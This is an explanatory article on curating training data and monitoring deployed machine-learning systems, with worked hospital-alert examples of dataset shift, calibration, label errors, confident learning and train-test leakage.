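# Managing Training Data and Monitoring Performance in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

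## Why a learned system depends on its data

A machine-learning system is software that learns from examples, called training data, how inputs relate to outputs. A programmer writes the learning procedure, but the rule that turns a chest X-ray into a diagnosis, or a loan application into a credit score, comes from the data. Anyone who runs such a system therefore has to keep managing the training data and keep checking, after release, that the outputs are still right. These jobs belong together because a change in the world can make the system less accurate even when its code hasn't changed.

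### Written rules and fitted parameters

Most software follows rules that programmers write. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of an online shop. When a customer clicks to add an item to the cart, the program adds an entry to a database table that links the customer's ID to the product's. A programmer can write that rule down, work through odd cases such as an empty cart, and have the program running correctly before the first customer arrives. Recognising a spoken wake word such as "Hey Siri" is harder because a microphone collects about 44,000 measurements of the sound wave every second, and no one knows a rule that reliably maps those numbers to "yes" or "no".

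People can recognise the word themselves, though, so developers can collect many recordings and attach to each a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. They write a flexible program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, and then run a learning algorithm that searches for the parameter values that perform best on the labelled recordings. The program with its parameters fixed is the model.

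More formally, write $x_i$ for the input of example $i$, $y_i$ for its correct answer, $f$ for the model, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

What the developer wants is a small average loss over every case the system will meet in use. Nobody has all those cases, so, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, the average over the training examples serves as an approximation. The approximation is good only in so far as the examples resemble the cases in use. (A hand-written rule can go out of date too, for example when a tax rate changes, but then a programmer can find the line and correct it. A fitted model usually has no such line.)

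The same chapter describes a startup that learned this at great expense while developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples from sick patients were easy to get, but samples from healthy older men were not, so the company used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by picking up differences in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption that were unrelated to the disease. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) make the general point in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that local conditions affect a model only through its dataset, and that training uses every pattern in the data that helps prediction, whether it reflects disease or hospital routine.

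### Three ways the data can change

Let $X$ stand for the input and $Y$ for the correct answer. Their joint distribution, $P(X,Y)$, gives the frequency of every combination of the two, such as a particular set of blood results together with a particular diagnosis. It splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here $P(X)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of each answer given the input, which a predictive model tries to estimate. $P(Y)$ is the share of cases with each answer, and $P(X\mid Y)$ is the distribution of inputs among cases that share an answer. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the development data and the joint distribution in use. Drift is dataset shift that develops over time after release. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational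 software, follows the usual practice of classifying shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs, and its users then send it cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was never trained on drawings. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where a laboratory value that a model relies on heavily can become scarce because of a new screening protocol.

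In prevalence shift, also called label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Influenza causes much the same cough and fever in July as in January, but far more people have it in January.

In concept drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a translation system that picks the right word in one region will pick the wrong one in another. Job titles and fashions change over time as well. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which might once have been labeled bacterial pneumonia but after 2020 might mean COVID-19 pneumonia.

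It isn't always obvious which of these is happening, and the definitions overlap more than they seem to. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that under prevalence shift $P(Y\mid X)$ may change as well. A cough in January really is more likely to be influenza. Bayes' rule shows what separates this from concept drift. For a condition that is present ($Y=1$) or absent ($Y=0$),

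$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid X)}{P(Y=0\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid Y=1)}{P(X\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

Under prevalence shift, only the last ratio changes, and it changes by the same factor for every input, so one correction fixes all the predictions. Concept drift in the narrow sense can change the correct answer for some inputs but not others, so no single correction fixes it. It can also happen without any change in the inputs. If "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings overnight, the model would receive the same kinds of pictures as the day before, and only new labels would show that every answer was now wrong.

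Authors also disagree on terminology. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in $P(X,Y)$ and says that a growing number of publications do the same. Readers who meet the term in a paper or a vendor's manual should check which meaning the writer intends.

### An invented hospital alert

How much a shift matters depends on the measure of performance. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model that computes each patient's probability of having a serious condition and raises an alert when that probability reaches a fixed threshold. The hospital screens 10,000 patients a month, of whom 500 (5%) have the condition.

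Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Here it is 80%, so the hospital gets 400 true alerts and misses 100 cases. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged. Here it is 90%, so of the 9,500 patients without the condition, 950 set off a false alert. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

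$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Now let prevalence fall to 2% and leave everything else alone.

| | Baseline month | Month at lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 500 (5%) | 200 (2%) |
| True alerts | 400 | 160 |
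| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,140 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | about 30% | about 14% |

The code, the sensitivity and the specificity are the same in both columns, but a nurse who answers an alert in the second month finds a true case about one time in seven, down from nearly one in three in the first. The second month also has fewer missed cases. Deciding whether the alert is still worth answering requires a medical judgement about how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a false alarm.

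The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they can change with prevalence because the mix of patients tends to change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. If we read the top of that range as 0.5 percentage points, a fall in prevalence from 5% to 2% would raise the alert's specificity to about 91.5%, but its positive predictive value would still drop from 30% to about 16%.

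Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, and moving it trades one against the other. In a prostate cancer marker study that Monaghan and colleagues use as an example, raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.15 lowered sensitivity from 98% to 72% and increased specificity from 16% to 57%.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the baseline month, 500 patients have the condition and 9,500 don't, which makes 4.75 million possible pairs with one patient from each group. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the patient with the condition has the higher score, with ties counting half. Because AUROC depends only on the order of scores, pure prevalence shift does not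 change it.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about half of the patients to whom it assigns a 50% risk should have the condition. Prevalence shift disrupts this match. If the alert was well calibrated at 5% prevalence, then at 2% prevalence a prediction of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 28%, by the odds formula above.

AUROC can't reveal this kind of error. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a less extreme case, EuroSCORE,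 which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. They report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

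### What a test before release can support

Before release, developers usually set aside some of their labelled examples and measure performance on those. The result is informative, but the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the training data and share its local peculiarities. The 2023 paper describes a model that learned to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays and scored an AUROC of 0.78 on a randomly chosen test set. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient characteristics such as age and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details, including the scanner model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from how the hospitals handled their patients. The random split couldn't reveal this because the same scanners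 and routines were in both the training and test sets.

Testing a model at a second hospital helps, but the results then cover only two hospitals. One model for predicting death among COVID-19 inpatients was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Based on the spread of results, Van Calster and colleagues report that actual deaths at a further site could range from 0.23 to 1.89 times the predicted number. They call a single outside test "only a snapshot" of one place, period and population.

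Time matters as well as place. Lasko and colleagues define a site by both, so the same hospital some years later counts as a new site. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that researchers fitted to intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010 and applied to admissions from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not. That is a fairly mild loss over most of a decade. Change can also be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the time of the first COVID-19 cases.

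A pre-release test can show only that sensitivity was 80% and specificity 90% for the patients tested, in the hospitals and months the test covered. The hospital has to measure whether those figures still hold the next year.

### The order of the work

The work starts with data curation, which means selecting, labelling, checking and documenting the examples, and renewing them as the world changes. At release, the team records a baseline of inputs and performance to compare with later measurements. For the invented alert, the baseline is the first column of the table, together with the alert's AUROC, calibration and input distribution. The team needs the recorded 30% to recognise the later 14% as a fall.

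Monitoring then compares current inputs and results with the baseline. A large enough difference calls for a response, such as changing the threshold, retraining the model or switching the system off. Methods for this stage are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists questions that practitioners consider unsolved: how to set baselines, how large a deviation should trigger action, and what to do when correct answers arrive late or never. The report is mainly about systems that generate text and images, but the same questions arise for a hospital alert.

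Documentation has to be done alongside all the other work, and in some fields the law requires it. If the hospital lowers its alert threshold in March, sensitivity and the number of false alerts will both rise in April, and an analyst with no record of the threshold change could easily mistake the increases for drift.

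## Assembling, labelling and checking the training data

Teams tend to give data less care than models, and the resulting problems can compound. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues conducted interviews in 2020 with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building systems for uses such as cancer detection, lending and landslide detection. They used the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding harms that starts with a data problem. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% reported two or more in a single project. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and relied on the participants' own accounts, so the 92% figure isn't an industry-wide rate. Cascades caused by differences between tidy training data and messier physical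 conditions took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after release.

### Stating the conditions of use and covering them

Curation starts with a written statement of where the system will work and on whom. For the invented hospital alert, this might be "all adults admitted to any ward, at any hour, with results from either of the hospital's two laboratory analysers". The team can check the data against each phrase before training, and would see, for example, if every record came from the same analyser.

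Teams that skip this step usually train on whatever data they have. One American practitioner told Sambasivan and colleagues about a clean-energy model that used satellite data from the US Northeast and didn't work in the target region, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. An Indian team predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed the locations, and most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data.

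A much larger dataset has the same weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, that researchers use to compare document classifiers. All the pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and date from roughly the 1950s to 2006. Seven models that classify the page image scored between 89% and 93% on the collection's own test pages, but their scores fell by 22 to 28 percentage points on 1,002 pages from other sources. The scores of two models that read only the text fell by 4 to 6 points, presumably because wording differs less between archives than the appearance of scans.

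Training data can also include too few cases from a group, and an overall score can hide the problem. Suppose 20 of the 500 true cases in the alert's baseline month belong to a small group of patients, and the alert catches only 10 of them. If it catches 390 of the other 480, overall sensitivity is still 80%. The team has to compute results for each group separately to see the problem, and even then 20 cases are too few to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 20 runs from about 30% to 70%. The remedy is to deliberately collect more cases from that group.

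Developers of automated vehicles do this on a large scale because the events that matter most to them are rare. Their fleets record far more video than anyone could upload or label, so they usually rely on a trigger, a small program on the car that saves a short clip when some condition holds. The condition might be that the driver brakes hard or takes over the wheel, that the camera and radar give conflicting readings about whether something is ahead, or that software running in the background plans a different path from the driver's. Engineers can also send the cars a rough detector for a particular object, such as a bicycle mounted on the back of another car. Labellers check the clips that come back, and the developer adds some to the training data, keeps others for testing, and repeats the search with the improved model.

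Even a crude trigger can make rare events much easier to find. Suppose 100 clips in a million contain the event, and the trigger fires on 80% of those and on 1% of the rest. Labellers would then review about 10,080 clips and find 80 events, compared with about one in the same number of randomly chosen clips. But a trigger finds only events that its designers thought to describe or that happen to disturb the driver or the sensors. The event is also far more common in the selected clips than in ordinary driving, so a developer also needs a random sample of ordinary driving to estimate real frequencies and false alarms.

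### Choosing and defining the label

A reference label is often a proxy, a substitute for something harder to observe. A hospital may use a diagnosis code as the label for a disease, although the code records that a doctor suspected the disease, ordered a test and entered the result. A bank learns whether a borrower repaid only if it approved the loan.

Suppose 500 patients have a condition but only 400 receive the code for it. A model trained on the codes flags 320 of those 400, and also 20 of the 100 uncoded patients. Its sensitivity is 80% when measured against the codes, but 68% (340 out of 500) when measured against the disease. If the uncoded patients come mostly from a group that doctors test less often, the model will learn to give that group low scores, and a test set with the same codes will make those scores look accurate. No one can detect this error from the dataset alone, so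 someone has to examine a random sample of patients, including patients without the code.

Once the team has chosen what to label, it has to write down how. The organisers of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of their 16 categories. Larson and Leach wrote some, and seven volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages against them. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, because another category fitted better, several fitted equally well, or none fitted at all. The rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31% for letters. The errors also had a direction: of the 3,878 "letters" to which the reviewers gave a new label, 84% were memos. This pattern points to an undefined boundary. Careless labellers would have scattered their mistakes over many categories. (The reviewers' own criteria describe the line between letter and memo as often unclear, so some of these verdicts are open to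 argument too.)

Good instructions seem to be a better use of money than checking the labels afterwards. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) asked 924 labellers to outline surgical instruments in video frames. The labellers worked for four annotation companies or through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and each received one of three sets of instructions: 168 words of text, 446 words of text, or 961 words with pictures. The companies had experienced staff review and correct the outlines before delivery. With either of the longer sets of instructions, this review made no difference to the median overlap with the reference outlines at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the others, whereas better instructions helped much more. In an earlier analysis of 14,040 images, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*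 (2022), Rädsch and colleagues found that example pictures significantly improved the labels but longer text alone did not. A team with a fixed budget should therefore probably spend it first on adding pictures of difficult cases to the instructions.

### Labelling twice and settling disagreements

Having two people label the same examples independently will show where the instructions are unclear. Suppose two labellers each label 100 images, and both mark the same 20 as positive and the same 65 as negative. They disagree on the remaining 15, of which labeller A marks 10 as positive and labeller B marks the other 5 as positive.

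| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: negative | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 images, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. Some of this would happen by chance. If A marked 30% of images as positive at random and B marked 25%, they would agree on

$$p_e = 0.30\times 0.25 + 0.70\times 0.75 = 0.60$$

of the images. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the labellers achieved:

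$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.625$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Values between 0.61 and 0.80 are commonly called "substantial", but labellers can still disagree often at that level. At least one labeller called 35 of these images positive, and the labellers agreed on only 20 of them.

Percentage agreement is even less informative when positives are rare. If the two labellers had agreed on 2 positives and 83 negatives, with the same 10 and 5 disagreements, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but chance would have produced nearly 83% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.13.

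The team then has to settle disagreements between annotators. In *Automatic Recognition and Prognostic Prediction of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, two pathologists labelled every image independently, and a third, more senior pathologist resolved any differences. The chest X-ray project in *Tuberculosis in households with infectious cases in Kampala city* instead rejected a label, or the whole image, if its annotators disagreed. Rejection takes less work and leaves cleaner labels, but it removes the cases that experts find hard. The resulting test set will be easier than the cases seen in the clinic, so the measured accuracy will be too high. A team that rejects images should at least report how many and keep them as a separate test set.

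High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Two labellers who follow the same mistaken instruction will agree perfectly.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a system gives the correct answer for 95% of cases in a two-class task, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. The system will appear to be right in two situations: its answer and the label are both correct, or both are wrong (with two classes, two wrong answers match). Its apparent accuracy is

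$$0.95\times 0.95+0.05\times 0.05=0.905$$

or 90.5%. Half of the apparent errors are really errors in the labels. Even a perfect system would score only 95%.

This assumes that the system's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes. Apparent accuracy would be 90% if the two never coincided, and 100% if the system made exactly the same mistakes as the labels. The second possibility is more worrying because training and test labels usually come from the same process, and a model can learn the errors of that process.

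Larson and Leach found this in the 1,166 test pages to which their reviewers had assigned a new category. LayoutLMv3, an accurate model that reads both text and layout, gave the old, incorrect label for 76% of these pages and the corrected one for 16%. A much simpler text classifier gave the old label for 57%. Part of LayoutLMv3's score on the original test therefore came from reproducing incorrect labels.

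When a model and a label disagree, either can be wrong. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a sound way to find out which. Three epidemiologists re-scored 84 blood images without knowing the original labels. All 44 images on which the model and the label disagreed were mixed with 40 on which they agreed. The panel agreed with the model on 6 of its 11 apparent false positives but on only 3 of its 33 apparent false negatives. It also disagreed with the original label on 5 of the 20 images that were negative according to both the model and the label, which a review of only the disagreements would have missed.

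### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Experts can't check every label in a large dataset, so developers use programs to choose which ones experts should check. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes the simplest method, which flags every example whose label differs from the model's preferred answer. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out a more careful version, called confident learning, in *Confident Learning* and released it as the software package Cleanlab.

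The method needs a predicted probability of every class for every example, from a model that did not train on that example. Developers usually get these by cross-validation: they divide the data into parts, train on all but one, predict for the part left out, and rotate. Next, the method sets a threshold for each class. Write $\tilde y$ for the given label, which may be wrong, and $n_j$ for the number of examples with given label $j$. The threshold is the average probability that the model assigns to class $j$ among those examples:

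$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x:\,\tilde y=j}\hat p(j\mid x)$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for memos and 0.60 for letters. If the model gives a page labelled "letter" a probability of 0.85 for memo and 0.15 for letter, the page passes the memo threshold, so confident learning counts it as a letter that is probably a memo. Another page labelled "letter" gets 0.55 for memo and 0.45 for letter. The simple method would flag it, but confident learning leaves it out of the count because it passes neither threshold. If an example passes several thresholds, confident learning takes the class with the highest probability. Having a separate threshold for each class keeps the method from flagging many letters just because the model is overconfident about memos.

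The counts go into a table whose rows are the given labels and whose columns are the probable true labels. Once each row is rescaled to add up to the number of examples with that label, the share of the total that lies off the diagonal is an estimate of the error rate. The table also shows which classes people confuse.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag suspect labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They then showed each flagged example (or, for the two largest datasets, a random sample of them) to five Mechanical Turk workers and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10%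 for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. ImageNet, probably the best-known photograph collection of its time, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. But according to the study's calculations, if mislabelled examples made up 6 percentage points more of the ImageNet test data, a small model called ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The study is five years old, but its advice to correct the test labels first is still sound.

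The accuracy of Cleanlab's flags varies by dataset. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tested the tool at known error rates. With 5% of labels wrong, Cleanlab found 83% of the errors in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but only a quarter of its flags were correct. On handwritten digits, more than 95% of its flags were correct. Confident learning can also misestimate the overall error rate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that the method estimated a rate of 34.7% on CIFAR-100N, an image set with a true rate of 41.3%.

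Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, but labellers make more mistakes on blurred or unusual images. A more basic problem is that the model is trained on the same labels it is used to check. If most memos of a certain kind are labelled "letter", the model will predict "letter" for them with high confidence, and the method won't flag the errors. Larson and Leach found that confident learning failed on RVL-CDIP for this reason, so they resorted to reading every page.

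A person should check any label that a model flags as possibly wrong, preferably without seeing the model's prediction. *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* used Cleanlab to correct the labels of its training, validation and test images, aiming to assess the model more reliably. Correcting the test labels this way is circular, because moving them towards one model's predictions will raise the score of any similar model, whether or not the new labels are better.

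### Separating training data from test data

Leakage occurs when training or testing includes information that the system will not have in use, which makes the system look better than it is. The simplest case is near-identical copies. Larson and Leach found that 35% of RVL-CDIP's test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, such as the same order form filled in for a different purchase. Standard tools that compare compact fingerprints of images miss many of these duplicates because scanner noise or a few different words change the fingerprint. Larson and Leach used an image model to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the details of the image and the text. On pairs they had judged by hand, this method found 83% of true matches and no false ones, so 35% is probably an underestimate.

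When the researchers removed the duplicated test pages, models trained on the collection scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. To check whether the remaining pages were harder, the researchers tested image models that had never trained on the collection. Those models' scores changed by between −0.1 and +1.4 points, so the loss came mostly from the trained models' familiarity with the copies. Splitting the collection again at random would not have helped, because the copies were spread evenly through it.

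*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) suggests keeping the test data's overlap with the training data low, "such as less than 10%". That limit seems lenient. If a system gets every copied example right and 80% of the others, 10% overlap raises its score from 80% to 82%, and published improvements are often smaller than two points.

In medicine, the copies are usually different images of the same person. A widely used set of brain scans for tumour classification contains 3,064 image slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the slices to training, all 13 slices from a patient will fall on the same side of the split only about one time in 18. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a popular collection that reuses these scans. It could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images to the original patients, and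 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in the training data.

This matters because a model can learn marks of where a slide or scan came from instead of the disease. Cells from one patient's slide, for example, share the same stain, lighting and camera noise. *EMFE* (2026), a paper on malaria detection, cites two earlier comparisons. In one, accuracy was 98.6% when cells from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and 95.9% when they could not. In the other, the figures were 96.9% and 78.0%. For tissue slides, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 percentage points. The size of the effect evidently varies a lot, and some of it may not come from recognising patients. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) points out that changing how images are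 allocated also changes the mix of cases in each set.

The rule is to assign whole patients to training or test before doing anything else. Splitting by time alone isn't enough because a patient who returns later will be on both sides, as *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) notes. Splitting by patient alone still leaves both sides sharing the kind of hospital details that inflated the hip-fracture model's score. A developer with data from hospitals A, B and C might train on A and B up to 2023 and keep three test sets, all without training patients: A and B in 2024, C up to 2023, and C in 2024. The first shows the effect of time, the second the effect of place, and the third their combined effect.

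Leakage can also enter through the inputs. A model that predicts sepsis from the hospital record will do very well if the record includes the antibiotics that doctors ordered after recognising it. Typical signs of leakage are an implausibly high score and one input that accounts for most of it. The developer has to check that each input's value would have existed at the moment of prediction. A subtler example is RVL-CDIP, where 92% of pages carry identification codes from the tobacco lawsuits, which a company's new invoices will not have. A classifier given only features of those codes chose the right category 69% of the time. The accuracy of Donut, a public model trained on the collection, fell from 95% to 84% when the codes were erased.

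### Whether more data would do instead

Curation is slow, and many developers would rather collect ten times as much data and let the errors average out. For random errors there is something to this. Suppose that for some kind of input the true probability of a positive answer is $p$, and labellers flip each label with probability $e$. With unlimited data, the model learns

$$q=p(1-e)+(1-p)e$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so a model that picks the likelier answer will still pick correctly. With less data, the random errors make it harder to tell which answer is likelier, and adding examples helps.

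Experiments partly support this. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* reports that models tolerated about 10% wrong training labels in a yes-or-no task and 20% in tasks with more categories. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), which used genetic sequences, one classifier's predictions hardly changed as the researchers altered more labels at random, and a second began to diverge only when about 75% of the labels were wrong. A neural network became erratic much sooner. The type of model also matters in banking. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) found that corrupted training data significantly harmed only two of its models, although wrong labels could degrade performance considerably.

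Removing suspected labelling errors does not always improve a model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) removed suspect training examples from a dataset of 870,514 apps and found no improvement in AUROC in any setting. Only 7,598 apps were flagged by all three detectors, many of these were difficult cases the model needed, and the test labels still contained the same kinds of error.

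But the formula also shows that more data doesn't correct the error random mislabelling causes in predicted probabilities. If a patient's true risk is 2% and labellers flip 5% of labels at random, the model learns a risk of 6.8%. Ten times as much data only brings its estimate closer to 6.8%. This error is serious for a system whose users act on the probability, such as the hospital alert.

Systematic errors don't average out, and the best evidence again comes from RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach corrected labels and discarded pages that fitted no single category, which left about 297,000 of the 320,000 training pages, and then retrained their models. Despite the smaller training set, the retrained image models scored 3 to 4 points higher than before on the collection's own test pages and 10 to 16 points higher on pages from other sources. Testing only on the collection's own pages would have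 missed most of the benefit.

More data from the same source can't cover conditions that the source lacks. Another million tobacco documents would not have included a modern invoice. Collecting more does help with a group that is present but rare, since ten times the data brings ten times as many of its members, but a targeted search is usually much cheaper. It seems sensible to spend first on the definitions and the test labels, then on missing conditions, and then on random mistakes in the training labels.

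### Checking, documenting and versioning the result

Programs can catch many plain faults before training. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, describe validation systems that work like the unit tests programmers write for code. Typical tests ask whether every expected column is there, whether values lie in a possible range, and whether one thing has several names, as when a table contains both "New York" and "NYC". In experiments with fifteen learning algorithms, their results agreed with earlier work in which repairing missing values and wrong labels was more likely to help than removing duplicates or inconsistent names. (Duplicates that straddle the training and test data are another matter, as above.)

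Checks should run on each column and each site separately. A table with 30 columns is 97% complete even when one column is empty, and that column may be the laboratory value the model relies on most. Simple checks can find unexpected errors. *Reliability of a convolutional neural network in segmenting multiple sclerosis lesions* reports that one test patient's reference annotation was found only afterwards to be blank, and that removing it improved the results substantially. Some checks use models. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* offers tools that flag X-rays whose tags give the wrong body part, view or rotation.

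The documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the dataset understand it without asking the team. It should state the intended population, the sources and dates, what the team excluded and why, and any known gaps. It should also give the labelling instructions and their revisions, the figures for agreement between labellers, and how the team settled disagreements, searched for duplicates and split the data. Researchers have proposed standard forms for this, such as datasheets and data cards. In Sambasivan and colleagues' interviews, 21% of practitioners had suffered a cascade from poor documentation between organisations. They mostly discovered it by chance while looking through individual records, and some had to discard the whole dataset. Article 10 of the AI Act makes data governance a legal duty for high-risk systems in the European Union.

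Versioning means that the team never silently changes a dataset. Each release gets a fixed identifier, every trained model records which one it used, and old releases stay available. The results for LayoutLMv3 show why:

| Training labels | Test pages and labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All pages, original labels | 94.8% |
| Original | Training duplicates removed, original labels | 93.0% |
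| Original | Corrected labels | 94.6% |
| Corrected | Corrected labels | 97.5% |

A rise in accuracy from 94.8% to 97.5% could mean that the model improved or that the new test set is easier. To find out, the team has to score the old model on the new test set as well, which here gives 94.6%.

The record has to include the software that prepares the data. RVL-CDIP consists of images, so models that read text depend on a separate program to extract it. Larson and Leach trained four models on the output of two such programs and found accuracy differences of 4.1 to 8.3 points, several times the gap between successive generations of the LayoutLM models. If a hospital or a bank replaced a component like this after release, accuracy could change by as much. Unless the baseline names the component and its version, the team may spend weeks looking for the cause among its patients or customers.

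## How accuracy falls while the code stays the same

Many of the changes that make a deployed model less accurate are routine decisions by people who have nothing to do with it. For example, a laboratory replaces its software, a hospital takes over a rural clinic, or an insurer starts paying more for one diagnosis than for another. Other changes, such as the spread of a new virus, happen without anyone deciding on them. Each kind of change tends to affect the data in its own way, and a team that can recognize these patterns will find the cause sooner.

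### A broken or altered data feed

Suppose the invented hospital alert uses blood glucose, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the laboratory's new software starts sending millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the usual unit in many other countries. For glucose, 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL, so a normal result of 100 now arrives as 5.6, and a dangerously high 300 as 16.7. The model receives the number without its unit, so it scores both patients as if their blood glucose were extremely low.

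If the model is a logistic regression that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of the condition for each mg/dL, the log-odds fall by 0.94 for the patient with normal glucose, which cuts the predicted odds to about 39% of their correct value. For the patient at 300 mg/dL, they fall by 2.83, which divides the odds by 17. The error is therefore worst for the patients with the highest glucose, whom this model should score as most at risk. It is easy to overlook because alerts become rarer, and nurses seldom complain about missing alerts. A plot of average glucose by day would immediately show an overnight fall to one-eighteenth of the previous value. If only one of the hospital's two analysers had changed, the average would fall by about half and the values would form two separate clusters.

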